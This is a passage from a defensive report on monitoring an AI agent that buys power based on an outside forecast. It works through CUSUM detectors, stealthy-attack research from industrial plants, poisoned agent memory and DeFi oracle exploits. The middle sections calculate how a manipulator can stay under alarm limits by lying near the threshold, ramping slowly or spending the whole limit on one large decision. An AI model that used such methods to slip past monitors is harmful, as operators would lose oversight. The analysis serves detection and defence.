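*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying what had driven their decisions, but that one style of prompting made the explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons can also change the decision, so an operator who adds "explain why" to the agent's instructions may be studying an agent that behaves slightly differently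 from the original.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes whether information changed a decision from whether the model mentioned it. If the factory's agent cites the provider on all 60 evenings, a reader can't tell from the citations which 30 decisions the provider's number changed. The cases to look for are evenings when a replay shows that the provider's number changed the decision but the agent gave another reason.

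### Innocent reasons for a rise

A source's influence can grow for innocent reasons. The provider may have become more accurate, so an agent that learns which sources to trust will rely on it more, as its owner intended. Another source may have failed. If the news service sent nothing for a month, the log will contain empty responses for that period, and the agent will have relied more on the provider's number. A cold season can also bring more forecasts close to 0.20, where even small honest disagreements change the decision.

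The company behind the agent's language model may also have updated it, and the new version may defer more to numbers. To check, the operator can run the old and current versions on both quarters' evenings:

| | Last quarter's evenings | This quarter's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the agent | 18 changes | 29 changes |
| Current version | 19 changes | 30 changes |

Here the agent's version makes almost no difference, so the rise comes from what the agent was reading. If the current version had produced 29 changes on last quarter's evenings, the agent would be the likely cause. When the old model is no longer available, the operator can still run the test in the second row, which is enough to identify the cause in this case.

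Even an honest provider can cause a strong lean towards buying. If a power station has closed and only the provider knows, the replay will show the same 25 changes out of 30. The operator has to check the outage notices to find out whether a station has closed, as with a gap between the two forecasts.

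## How much manipulation the monitors let through

A manipulator who knows about the monitors can choose lies they will probably miss. Detectors have missed small distortions before, such as the altered weather inputs to GenCast and the one-point changes to the stock adviser's risk scores. The operator therefore needs to know how much harm a manipulator could do without setting off an alarm.

### Stealthy attacks on industrial plants

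Engineers who protect water and chemical plants have studied this problem for years, because someone who falsifies a sensor reading can choose how far to change it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows every setting of the detector and always stays just below its alarm limit. By definition, the detection rate against this attacker is zero, so it can't be used to compare detectors. The researchers instead compare the most damage the attacker can do per unit of time without setting off an alarm, at a given average time between false alarms.

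By that measure, detectors that keep a running total did better than detectors that judge each reading separately. In a room-sized water-treatment plant, the researchers tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level that rose more slowly than the real one. A CUSUM with a false alarm about every 170 minutes kept the error too small to make the tank overflow. The detector that judged each reading separately did so only at settings that caused many false alarms. That detector allows an error as large as its limit at every step, while a CUSUM that has reached its limit allows only an error as large as its allowance. For the factory, the rule that raises an alarm at three standard deviations would allow a gap of 0.18 every evening, and the CUSUM would allow 0.03.

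An undetected attack can still fail. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) simulated a chemical reactor that becomes unsafe above a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals. The simulated attackers falsified readings for 20 hours without triggering an alarm, but the pressure stayed at safe levels. The researchers concede that such a well-informed attacker may be unrealistic, but they assume one to find the worst case.

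### The limit on the average gap

The factory's CUSUM has an allowance of 0.03 and a limit of 0.30. After *n* evenings without an alarm, the gaps therefore can't have added up to more than

0.30 + 0.03*n*

whatever the manipulator did. Cárdenas and colleagues derive the same limit for an attacker who adds a constant amount. The average gap can be as high as 0.33 for a single evening, 0.06 over ten evenings, or 0.031 over a year.

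Suppose the seller of backup power owns the provider, cannot see the reference, and adds 0.03 every evening. The gap's ordinary variation pushes the total past the limit after 38 days on average, by which time the factory has lost about $40.

If the seller can see the reference, perhaps because it is a public market price, it can calculate the running total and add less when the total is high. It can then keep the average gap close to 0.03 indefinitely. If honest probabilities near the threshold are evenly spread between 0.15 and 0.20, a steady 0.03 has this effect:

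- Evenings pushed to 0.20 or above: those from 0.17 to 0.20, or three-fifths of 44 = about 26
- Average loss on each purchase: $200 − $185 = $15
- Yearly cost: 26 × $15 = about $390

Without a monitor, the seller could add 0.05 and cost the factory about $1,100.

The seller would also have to imitate the gap's usual variation, since a gap of exactly 0.03 every evening would look odd. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) reports that a CUSUM often misses attackers who cancel the visible effects of their tampering. PASAD, which looks for changes in the pattern of readings over time, consistently did better.

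The seller doesn't have to avoid alarms completely, either. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks, which cause alarms only as often as false alarms normally occur. An operator who expects a false alarm every year or two would see no more alarms than usual.

### Lying only near the threshold

The $390 figure assumes that the seller inflates every evening's forecast by the same amount, but most of those changes don't lead to an extra purchase. If the seller adds 0.05 only on the 12% of evenings when the honest probability is between 0.15 and 0.20, it still gets all 44 extra purchases, but the average shift over the year is only 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006.

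Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average time to an alarm:

days ≈ (exp(2*κb*) − 2*κb* − 1) / (2*κ*²)

Here *κ* is the allowance minus the shift, and *b* is the limit plus 1.166, all in standard deviations of the gap. A shift of 0.006 is 0.1 standard deviations, so *κ* is 0.4, *b* is 6.166, and the wait is about 415 days. If the seller raises those evenings only to 0.20, the average shift is 0.003 and the wait is about 620 days. Both figures assume the same shift every evening. Concentrating it on a few evenings makes the gap more erratic, which shortens the waits to about 325 and 560 days.

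Even then, an alarm would be weak evidence of manipulation, because an honest provider also triggers one every 931 days. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) analyses the general form of this strategy, in which the adversary reduces its effect as the operator tolerates fewer false alarms.

The operator can respond by testing the near-threshold evenings separately. The fixed test described earlier needs about nine of these evenings to detect an added 0.05, and they take about 75 calendar days to collect. A CUSUM confined to the same evenings does about as well, and the operator doesn't need to know when the lying began. It can use a lower limit because it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* lists a published average of 117 observations between false alarms for a limit of three standard deviations,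 which is about 980 calendar days here. With that limit, the CUSUM would detect an added 0.05 after about eight near-threshold evenings, or 70 calendar days. If the seller raised the forecasts only to 0.20, detection would take about six months.

The separate test is faster because it leaves out evenings without manipulation, which would dilute the evidence. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) measures an attack's stealth by the log-likelihood, which here means how much better manipulation explains the gaps than normal behaviour does. Each evening with a shift of *s* adds an average of *s*² / (2 × 0.06²) to this evidence. A shift of 0.05 on known evenings, which make up 12% of the total, therefore adds about 0.042 a day on average, while a shift of 0.006 every evening adds 0.005.

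These calculations assume that the gaps are independent and, more seriously, that the operator knows which evenings are near the threshold. The operator can't use the provider's forecasts to identify those evenings, because the seller has changed the forecasts. Choosing evenings when the provider's forecast is high would also make an honest provider look biased, since its forecast will often be above the reference on those evenings by chance. The operator therefore has to use the reference to choose the evenings, and compare their gaps with those on similar evenings in the baseline period.

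The factory's reference is too rough to pick out the near-threshold evenings reliably. If its typical error is 0.06, it will identify only 31% of the evenings when the honest probability is between 0.15 and 0.20, and it will wrongly place many other evenings in that range. If only a quarter of the chosen evenings are near the threshold, the average shift across all the chosen evenings is 0.0125 instead of 0.05. The fixed test then needs 16 times as many chosen evenings, which would take more than three years to collect if it still selects 12% of all evenings. A reference with a typical error of 0.02 would correctly identify about two-thirds of the near-threshold evenings.

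### A manipulator who sees the reference and chooses the evenings

The CUSUM hardly limits a seller with both advantages. The gaps can add up to 11.25 in a year, and raising the forecasts for the 44 near-threshold evenings to exactly 0.20 uses about 1.1 of that. The seller could also bring the average gap back to zero by slightly lowering its forecasts on safe evenings, when the agent wouldn't buy anyway.

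The seller could also tell larger lies. Raising an honest probability *p* to 0.20 costs the factory an average of $1,000 × (0.20 − *p*). The seller could raise the forecast from 0.10 to 0.20 on about 112 evenings a year, which would cost the factory about $11,250.

| What the seller does | Sees the reference? | Average time to a CUSUM alarm | Cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 every evening | No | 14 days | $40 before the alarm |
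| Adds 0.03 every evening | No | 38 days | $40 before the alarm |
| Keeps the average gap at 0.03 | Yes | Can avoid one | $390 a year |
| Adds 0.05 near the threshold | No | About 325 days | $1,000 before the alarm |
| Raises 44 evenings to 0.20 | Yes | Can avoid one | $1,100 a year |
| Raises 112 evenings from 0.10 to 0.20 | Yes | Can avoid one | $11,250 a year |

Other monitors would catch the most expensive version. If the operator ran the betting test only on forecasts of 0.20, and the true chance was 0.10, the gambler would need about 82 outcomes to reach $20. At 112 false forecasts a year, that would take about nine months. The same test would take decades to detect the version that raises the forecast on only 44 evenings. Together, the monitors therefore push a careful seller towards smaller lies near the threshold.

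Paired replay does better against those. If the operator replays 240 evenings over a year, about 29 of them will include one of the seller's extra purchases. At the earlier rate of 18 changed decisions in 60, an honest provider would produce 72 changes, and the number of changes toward buying would typically differ from the number away from it by about nine through chance. An excess of 29 would stand out, as long as an honest provider's changes split evenly. The seller can hide a raised forecast by lowering another one, but it can't cancel the extra purchases in the replay without giving up sales.

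### False alarms and permitted harm

The operator can permit less harm by choosing a smaller allowance, at the price of more false alarms. With the limit kept at 0.30, and an alarm only for rising gaps, the choices are roughly these:

| Allowance | Days between false alarms | Yearly harm from an even shift | Yearly harm if the seller chooses the evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 60 | $16 | $2,500 |
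| 0.015 | 142 | $100 | $5,800 |
| 0.03 | 931 | $390 | $11,250 |
| 0.045 | 9,200 | $890 | $16,700 |

Both harm columns assume the seller can see the reference. The last column covers the CUSUM alone, with no offsetting lies on safe evenings. Halving the allowance reduces the harm from an even shift by three quarters, because fewer evenings cross the threshold and each extra purchase is closer to being worthwhile.

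The operator can avoid the extra false alarms by raising the limit as it lowers the allowance. Each setting in this table, based on figures from Bourazas, gives about one false alarm every 1,000 days.

| Allowance | Limit | Days to detect an added 0.05 | Days to detect an added 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.015 | 0.52 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.006 | 0.89 | 21 | 7 |

The middle setting looks like a good tradeoff, since it permits a quarter of the harm from an even shift and delays detection by only about a day. The last setting would cause frequent false alarms, because an average gap estimated from 90 days is typically off by about 0.006, which would use up the whole allowance.

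A better reference permits less harm without more false alarms. If the gap's standard deviation fell from 0.06 to 0.03, the standard settings would give an allowance of 0.015, and the harm from an even shift would fall to about $100. Urbina and colleagues found the same benefit when they attacked the acidity control in their water plant. An undetected attacker needed over five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic when the detector used their best model of the process, compared with under three minutes when it used either of the two simpler models. But the better model only slowed the attacker, and no model helps if the attacker controls everything the detector compares. For example, a seller that could falsify both the provider's forecast and the reference would leave no gap between them.

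### Slow ramps

A rolling 90-day baseline allows much more harm than these tables show, because the CUSUM then measures only about the last 45 days of a steady rise.

A seller that can see the reference could keep the measured shift at the allowance of 0.03, so that the CUSUM's total need never rise, by raising its forecasts by 0.03 / 45, or about 0.00067, each day. The increases would add up to 0.24 in a year. After five months, an honest forecast of 0.10 would have become 0.20, and the agent would be buying backup power on most evenings at an average loss of about $100.

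Against a fixed baseline, the same ramp exceeds the allowance on about day 45. If the seller keeps the gap free of scatter, the total reaches 0.30 around day 75, when the shift is 0.05.

Cárdenas and colleagues tested a more aggressive ramp, the geometric attack. The false readings drift very slowly at first and then grow quickly, reaching the alarm limit only at the end. It was the most successful of their three strategies because it did most of its damage after moving the reactor to a more vulnerable state. A seller could likewise behave well for months, keeping the running total near zero, and then use the whole limit on one valuable evening.

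### A single large decision

Suppose the factory's agent must decide once whether to reserve a large generator for $20,000, which would prevent a $100,000 loss if prices spiked. The threshold is again 0.20. If the honest probability is 0.10 and the provider states 0.25, the agent reserves the generator and overpays by $10,000 on average. The lie adds about 0.12 to the running total, far below the limit. It would also usually pass the three-standard-deviation rule, which is triggered by a gap of 0.18.

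Sudden attacks did little damage in the chemical reactor. The pressure responded slowly, so it had changed little by the time the attackers reached the alarm limit, and after that they could add only small errors. A purchase has no such delay, because the agent can commit the $20,000 seconds after it reads the forecast.

A much stricter rule for a single evening would help, but it would raise false alarms too often for daily use. An alarm at any gap above 0.10 would catch a lie of 0.15 about 80% of the time if the seller couldn't see the reference, but it would also raise a false alarm about every three weeks. If the operator applied the rule only to four large decisions a year, a false alarm would come about once every five years. The rule would still miss half of the lies that raised a forecast from 0.10 to exactly 0.20.

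*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) applies a similar approach to industrial plants. It bases warnings on how likely a stealthy attack is to push the plant into an unsafe state and how quickly, even if no detector has found anything wrong. The factory could do the equivalent by calculating, before any large purchase, how large a manipulation would change the decision and whether the monitors would have detected one of that size.

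### Secrecy and random checks

*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) says that to stay just under a CUSUM's limit, an attacker must know the measurements, the system's own estimates, the limit, the allowance and the previous value of the running total. The factory's limit and allowance are common defaults, so a provider could guess them. The provider can't calculate the running total without the reference, so the reference is the most important thing to keep secret. The operator should also record the provider's forecast before requesting the reference, so that the provider can't adjust one to fit the other.

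In the running example, keeping the reference secret cuts the loss from $390 a year to about $40 before the alarm. Secrecy helps much less against a seller that lies only near the threshold. It also helps less if the seller can predict the reference, for instance by putting its own thermometer near the factory, and it would give almost no protection against a seller that could predict the reference to within 0.01. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* finds that detection depends on how large the errors in the attacker's model are compared with the noise.

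Varying the settings at random makes them harder to exploit, even for a manipulator who knows the general method. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing a detector's threshold at random each period, so that some periods have few false alarms and others limit what an attacker can do undetected. Changing only the limit would help the factory little, because the allowance determines how large a gap can last without setting off the alarm. If the operator secretly switched some months to an allowance of 0.006, a seller holding the gap at 0.03 would add 0.024 to the total each evening and set off the alarm in about 13 days.

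Running two CUSUMs side by side, one with each allowance, would catch this seller without any randomness and with almost no extra computation. Random checks are more useful when each check takes a lot of computation or money, as with paired replays or a reference forecast that the operator has to buy. An operator that buys a reference forecast on a random tenth of evenings, deciding only after the provider has answered, will check about four of the seller's 44 false forecasts each year. Four gaps between the provider's forecast and the reference are too few to prove a shift of 0.05, but the seller can't predict which evenings will be checked and be honest only on those.

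## Responding to an alarm and limiting one provider's power

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator knows that something may have changed but not what. The factory's operator can find the cause faster by running the checks in a fixed order.

### Finding the cause

The first steps use records the operator already has, and the provider can't see them.

1. Check the log and the outcome source. A changed query or a number in the wrong unit can explain an alarm, and so can a false outcome.
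2. Compare the provider's forecasts with every available reference. If a second reference agrees with the provider, the first may have failed.
3. Send the probe questions to see whether the model still gives the same answers.
4. Replay a sample of decisions with the provider's forecast and with the reference, using both the old and the current version of the agent.
5. Ask the provider what changed on the date when the gap began to grow.

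The provider comes last because the question warns a dishonest one, which can then behave well until the operator loses interest.

Cases from decentralised finance (DeFi) show why the log comes first. In DeFi, programs on a blockchain lend and trade without staff, using prices from outside feeds called *price oracles*. Like the factory's agent, they spend money based on an outside number. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes a lender whose settings valued a token worth about $2,200 at just over a dollar. A glance at the logged price would have revealed the error.

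The table matches patterns of results to likely causes. The last column gives a cause that the tests can't rule out.

| Likely cause | Gap from the references | Probe answers | Replayed decisions | Could also be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | None, because all forecasts rise together | Same | No new lean towards buying | False data in an input they all share |
| The provider made a silent change | Grows from one date | Different | Often change in both directions | An interested provider that altered its model |
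| Someone tampered with an input | Grows, but providers with the same input agree | Same | Lean towards buying | True news that only those providers have |
| The provider has a stake in the decision | Grows, mostly near 0.20 | Same, unless it alters every answer | Lean towards buying | Tampering by an outsider who also knows the threshold |
| The agent changed | No change | Same | Old and current versions decide differently | A setting that changed along with the version |
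| The reference failed | Grows for one reference only | Same | Lean disappears with another reference | A false input shared by the provider and the other reference |

To tell the causes in the first column from those in the last, the operator needs outside facts, such as outage notices, an inspection of the weather station or a record of who owns the provider.

Even a complete record may not establish the motive. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that the lender Ploutos Money used a bitcoin price feed to value a dollar token, and that someone borrowed 187 ether, a cryptocurrency, against eight of those tokens. The borrower acted one block after the faulty setting took effect. That timing fits both the view of BlockSec's analysts that an outsider had been watching for configuration changes and many commenters' suspicion of an insider.

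### When most alarms are false

Suppose an operator monitors 100 providers for a year and two of them are manipulating their forecasts. The CUSUM for rising gaps raises a false alarm every 931 days on average, so each honest provider has about a 32% chance of triggering a false alarm during the year. Suppose the CUSUM catches 80% of the manipulators, and a replay then confirms 80% of those caught but wrongly implicates 5% of the honest providers that triggered alarms.

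| | Providers | Alarm during the year | Replay also points to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Honest | 98 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Share manipulating | 2% | 5% | 45% |

About 95% of the providers with an alarm are honest, as are slightly more than half of those still flagged after the replay. The second figure assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic because a poor reference could cause errors in both. Some alarms will also come from real but innocent changes, since silent updates are common.

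Suspending an honest provider costs the factory money. Suppose the provider's honest forecasts are worth $10 a day more to the factory than the fallback's, and manipulation would cost it $30 a day. A 30-day suspension loses $300 in forecast value but saves $900 if the provider is manipulating. Suspending on the first alarm alone loses about $255 on average, while suspending after a replay supports the alarm gains about $105. With these figures, **a long suspension pays only when the chance of manipulation is above one in three**.

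A short precaution is much cheaper than a long suspension. Switching to the fallback for two days costs $20 and usually allows enough time for the first four checks. The operator can therefore do this after every alarm and save the long suspension for alarms that the other checks support.

### Stopping the damage

The first response is to stop irreversible actions that depend on the suspect signal. For a large commitment, such as a $20,000 generator reservation, the agent can wait for a person's approval. The nightly purchase is harder to pause, because skipping it is also irreversible if a spike comes. For that purchase, the agent needs a fallback it can use the same evening.

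For the factory, the fallback is the rule based on its own thermometer. If that also fails, the agent should stop buying, which costs less on average than buying every day. The operator should test the fallback before any alarm and find out what else uses the suspect provider. LlamaRisk, risk adviser to the DeFi lender Aave, writes in *Post-Mortem* that when a faulty price hit Aave in March 2026, one of its first two priorities was to learn whether other markets were at risk.

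*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this step by blocking an agent's irreversible actions while any new memory is still waiting for validation. In test cases the team built themselves, it was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of five language models. But its first validation check accepts records from highly trusted feeds, however uncertain those records are. A forecast of 0.21 from such a provider would pass, so the system would help the factory mainly after the operator had lowered the provider's rating.

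Next, the operator marks the suspect period, which in the earlier CUSUM run would begin on evening 4. The true start could be earlier, especially if the forecasts rose slowly, so the operator should go back to the last date on which independent evidence, such as a set of probes, looked normal. Marking too many evenings requires some extra replays, but marking too few leaves false notes in the agent's memory.

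### Repairing the agent's memory

Labelling a false memory may not stop an agent from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company policy, marked as revoked where the system allowed, and the policy that replaced it. Two systems still returned the old policy, though one did so only when the researchers turned off its default filter. Both ranked it above the new one, and agents took the unsafe action it permitted in 43.1% of trials. The agents saw the text of both policies but not the label. Telling them to disregard outdated facts reduced the figure only to 37.2%, because they couldn't tell which facts were outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the agents could read them reduced it to zero.

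The operator must also find whatever the agent derived from the false signals. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that six ordinary memory systems left 70–94% of the affected material in use after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. Its method withdraws everything derived from the source, rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence, and puts back into use only the rebuilt items that pass a test. This leaves no affected material in use, but only if the system has recorded every derivation.

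Rebuilding worked much better when the researchers supplied a corrected source than when they only deleted the bad one. On one benchmark, the method restored 33% of the items it tried to rebuild after a correction and 5% after a deletion. On the other, the figures were 45% and 22%. The factory should therefore replace the suspect forecasts with reference forecasts instead of just deleting them.

Few systems record derivations well enough for this. *Always-On Agents* notes that summarising loses the links a repair would need to follow. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes about 140 lines of code that add such links to mem0, an open-source memory system, by treating everything in the model's input while it writes a memory as a source of that memory. A repair that follows these links tends to remove too much, because a memory may not depend on all of that input. The paper also reports that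 mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a second database.

If the links are missing but each memory names its original source, the operator can delete everything from the suspect provider. In tests in *memorywire* (2026), this was the best of seven ways to clean a poisoned memory, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because plausible false facts don't look suspicious. The same project built the tool and the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the exact scores. No automatic method could remove a false claim from an otherwise true note without losing the true part, so a person has to review those notes. *MemAudit* (2026) covers cases where no labels show which memories are false. It ranks memories for removal partly by estimating how much each contributed to the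 harm.

The agent shouldn't clean its memory unsupervised. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model with a general prompt that didn't identify the false memory. The agents removed or corrected the false memory while keeping every required true one in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

The factory has an easier option because its log contains a copy of the agent's notes from every evening. The operator can restore the notes from before the suspect period and rerun the later evenings with the reference forecast, so the agent writes new notes from better evidence. Any running averages and the weight the agent has learned to give the provider also need to be restored and recomputed. If that weight stays at 90%, the provider will have as much influence when it returns as it had before the alarm.

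### Replaying decisions and restoring the provider

The operator then replays the agent's decisions from the suspect period to find which ones the provider changed. In the CUSUM run, the agent bought on evenings 5, 9 and 13, when the reference forecasts were 0.09, 0.07 and 0.12. The three purchases cost $600. If the reference forecasts were right, the purchases prevented a total expected loss of $280, so the factory overpaid by $320. The operator can use that figure to ask for a refund, and can also cancel any orders that are still reversible.

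The operator should write down the conditions for restoring a provider before any alarm, when there is no pressure to decide either way. Reasonable conditions are that someone has explained the change, that the repaired memory has passed a replay, and that the provider has completed 30 evenings in which the operator records its forecasts but the agent doesn't see them. If the daily gap has a standard deviation of 0.06, its average over 30 independent evenings typically varies by 0.011, so a remaining shift of 0.05 would be obvious.

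A dishonest provider can behave well for 30 evenings, so a returning provider should have less influence than before, and the operator should keep comparing it with the old baseline. If the diagnosis shows that the alarm was false, the provider can return at once.

### Combining independent providers

Some attacks end before anyone can respond. In July 2026, an attacker took $23.75 million from the DeFi exchange Ostium in 5 minutes and 29 seconds, and Ostium suspended trading afterwards, according to Хакер's *Протокол Ostium потерял 23 миллиона долларов за 5 минут* (2026). In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes an attacker who drained another platform with a forged price update before the platform paused its network. To limit such losses, an operator needs rules that apply to every signal, whether or not there has been an alarm.

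One such rule is to take the median of several providers' forecasts. This limits the effect of a single extreme forecast, just as taking the median of repeated runs from one provider limits the effect of an extreme run. With three providers, one bad forecast can't move the median outside the range of the other two, while the average moves by a third of any change in that forecast.

For the factory, the median works like a majority vote, because it reaches the 0.20 threshold only when at least two of the three forecasts do. A dishonest provider can therefore decide the result only when the other two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If that happens on 15% of evenings, the provider still controls about 55 decisions a year.

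The average can be a better defence than the median against small lies. When the dishonest forecast is the middle one of three, a small lie moves the median by the full amount but the average by only a third. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) analyses a similar tradeoff for automated trading pools, which set prices from the amounts of two assets they hold. Suppose one pool holds $6 million and another $4 million, and an oracle weights their prices by pool size. An attacker can raise the weighted median by trading only in the larger pool. By the paper's formulas, raising the weighted median by 2% costs the attacker about $600, while raising the weighted average by the same amount costs about $1,000.

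Neither method works if one person can move all the sources. The standard example is the manipulation of Mango Markets, a DeFi exchange, in October 2022. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, describes it in *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023). Mango priced its own token, MNGO, at the average of its prices on three other exchanges. The complaint alleges that Avraham Eisenberg used two anonymous accounts to take both sides of a $19 million bet on MNGO. He then bought MNGO on all three exchanges within half an hour, raising its price from about $0.04 to $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91. The winning side of his bet was now worth over $200 million on paper, and he used it as collateral to borrow $114 million that he didn't intend to repay.

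A median would have given $0.45, still about eleven times the earlier price. The exchanges were separate, but so few people traded MNGO that one buyer could move the price on each. On the exchange where the price reached $0.45, he spent little more than $75,000.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024, but a judge vacated all the convictions in May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the trial was held in the wrong district and that the wire-fraud charge lacked a material misrepresentation. The ruling did not endorse the trading. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge didn't accept Mango's own rules as a measure of whether the purchases on other exchanges were lawful.

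### Caps, time averages and delays

Other limits slow signals down, including true warnings. Suppose a power station fails and the true probability of a spike jumps from 0.10 to 0.40. After that, each evening the agent fails to buy costs the factory $200 on average, because the expected loss is $400 and the purchase costs $200. The generator in the table costs $20,000 and would prevent a $100,000 loss.

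| Limit | Effect on the true warning | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three providers | No purchase until a second provider learns the news | $200 an evening |
| Forecast can rise by at most 0.05 a day | The agent uses 0.15, then 0.20, and buys on the second evening | $200 |
| Average of the last 24 hours | The average takes eight hours to reach 0.20 | $200 if the agent decides before then |
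| One-day wait before reserving the generator | No protection on the first day | $20,000 |

A cap on daily changes delays true and false warnings equally. A false jump from 0.10 to 0.25 would also reach 0.20 on the second evening, so the cap helps only if someone uses the extra day to check whether the warning is true.

Caps can also do harm when nobody is attacking, as happened at Aave in March 2026. Aave limits how fast its price for wstETH, a token that earns interest in ether, can rise, so that nobody can inflate the price and borrow against it. *Post-Mortem* explains that the cap grows over time from a reference price, which can itself rise by at most 3% every three days. An update should have raised the reference price from about 1.157 to 1.228, but the 3% limit held it to 1.192. The date attached to the reference price still moved forward as if the full increase had happened, so the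 calculation allowed for too little growth. The cap fell below the true price, Aave undervalued the token by 2.85%, and the error led to forced sales of about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. Aave cut new borrowing of the token to almost nothing while it corrected the price, then proposed restoring the old borrowing limits and compensating the borrowers.

A fixed price is the extreme form of a cap, and a lender that uses one keeps accepting collateral at full value after its real price collapses. BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again*, a brief report from a cryptocurrency exchange, describes lending markets that still valued the token USR at $1 after it had fallen to a few cents. It counts at least four such failures in 14 months.

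Time averages work well against brief distortions, as Polymarket's change to its Bitcoin contracts showed. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) simulates an attack that pushed the price of ether in one pool down to $889, while the time average stayed close to the fair price. The framework also suspends the feed when the two prices differ by more than 10%. A real crash would trigger the same suspension, leaving a lender without a price when it most needs one.

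An average also needs enough honest data. In February 2026, the lender YieldBlox relied on an average price that gave larger trades more weight. The security firm Halborn explains that the market's main dealer had withdrawn and real trading had stopped, which made the average easy to manipulate. The attacker took about $10.2 million, of which the network's operators froze $7.2 million. The formula worked as designed, but the system lacked a rule to ignore the price when too few people were trading.

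Delays suit large decisions that can wait. *Defending the Peg* (2026) uses one against attackers who borrow enough voting tokens to pass their own proposal on a DeFi platform. The platform waits for a fixed period after the vote before carrying out the proposal, which gives other users time to react. The factory could similarly wait a day before reserving the generator and check the outage notices in the meantime. It would need a way for a person to approve the reservation sooner in a real emergency.

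### Why a signature doesn't make a forecast true

A provider can attach a *digital signature* to each forecast, using a secret key that only it should have. The agent checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact number, so nobody changed it on the way. The signature also makes it hard for the provider to deny later that it sent 0.21. Signing and checking add almost no delay to urgent news, but a feed with an expired key would fail the check even if its data were correct.

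But a provider can sign a forecast it knows is false, or an honest one based on a temperature sensor that someone has heated. Chainlink, which supplies price oracles, acknowledges that an oracle can work properly while someone manipulates the market it reports on.

An attacker may also steal the signing key. In the Ostium attack, false bitcoin prices passed the signature check because they carried the signature of an authorised address. The attacker opened positions at $5,000 and closed them at $60,000 in the same transaction. Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* reports that the key is suspected to have been stolen. Хакер reports that it isn't known how the attacker passed the check, but that an update 151 days earlier had added the attacker's address as an administrator. Six audits had not prevented the attack, although one had warned eight months earlier about the risk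 of a compromised price-forwarding component.

The exchange needed to check the price as well as the signature. A rule rejecting any bitcoin price below half the price on other large exchanges would have stopped the $5,000 quote, whoever signed it.
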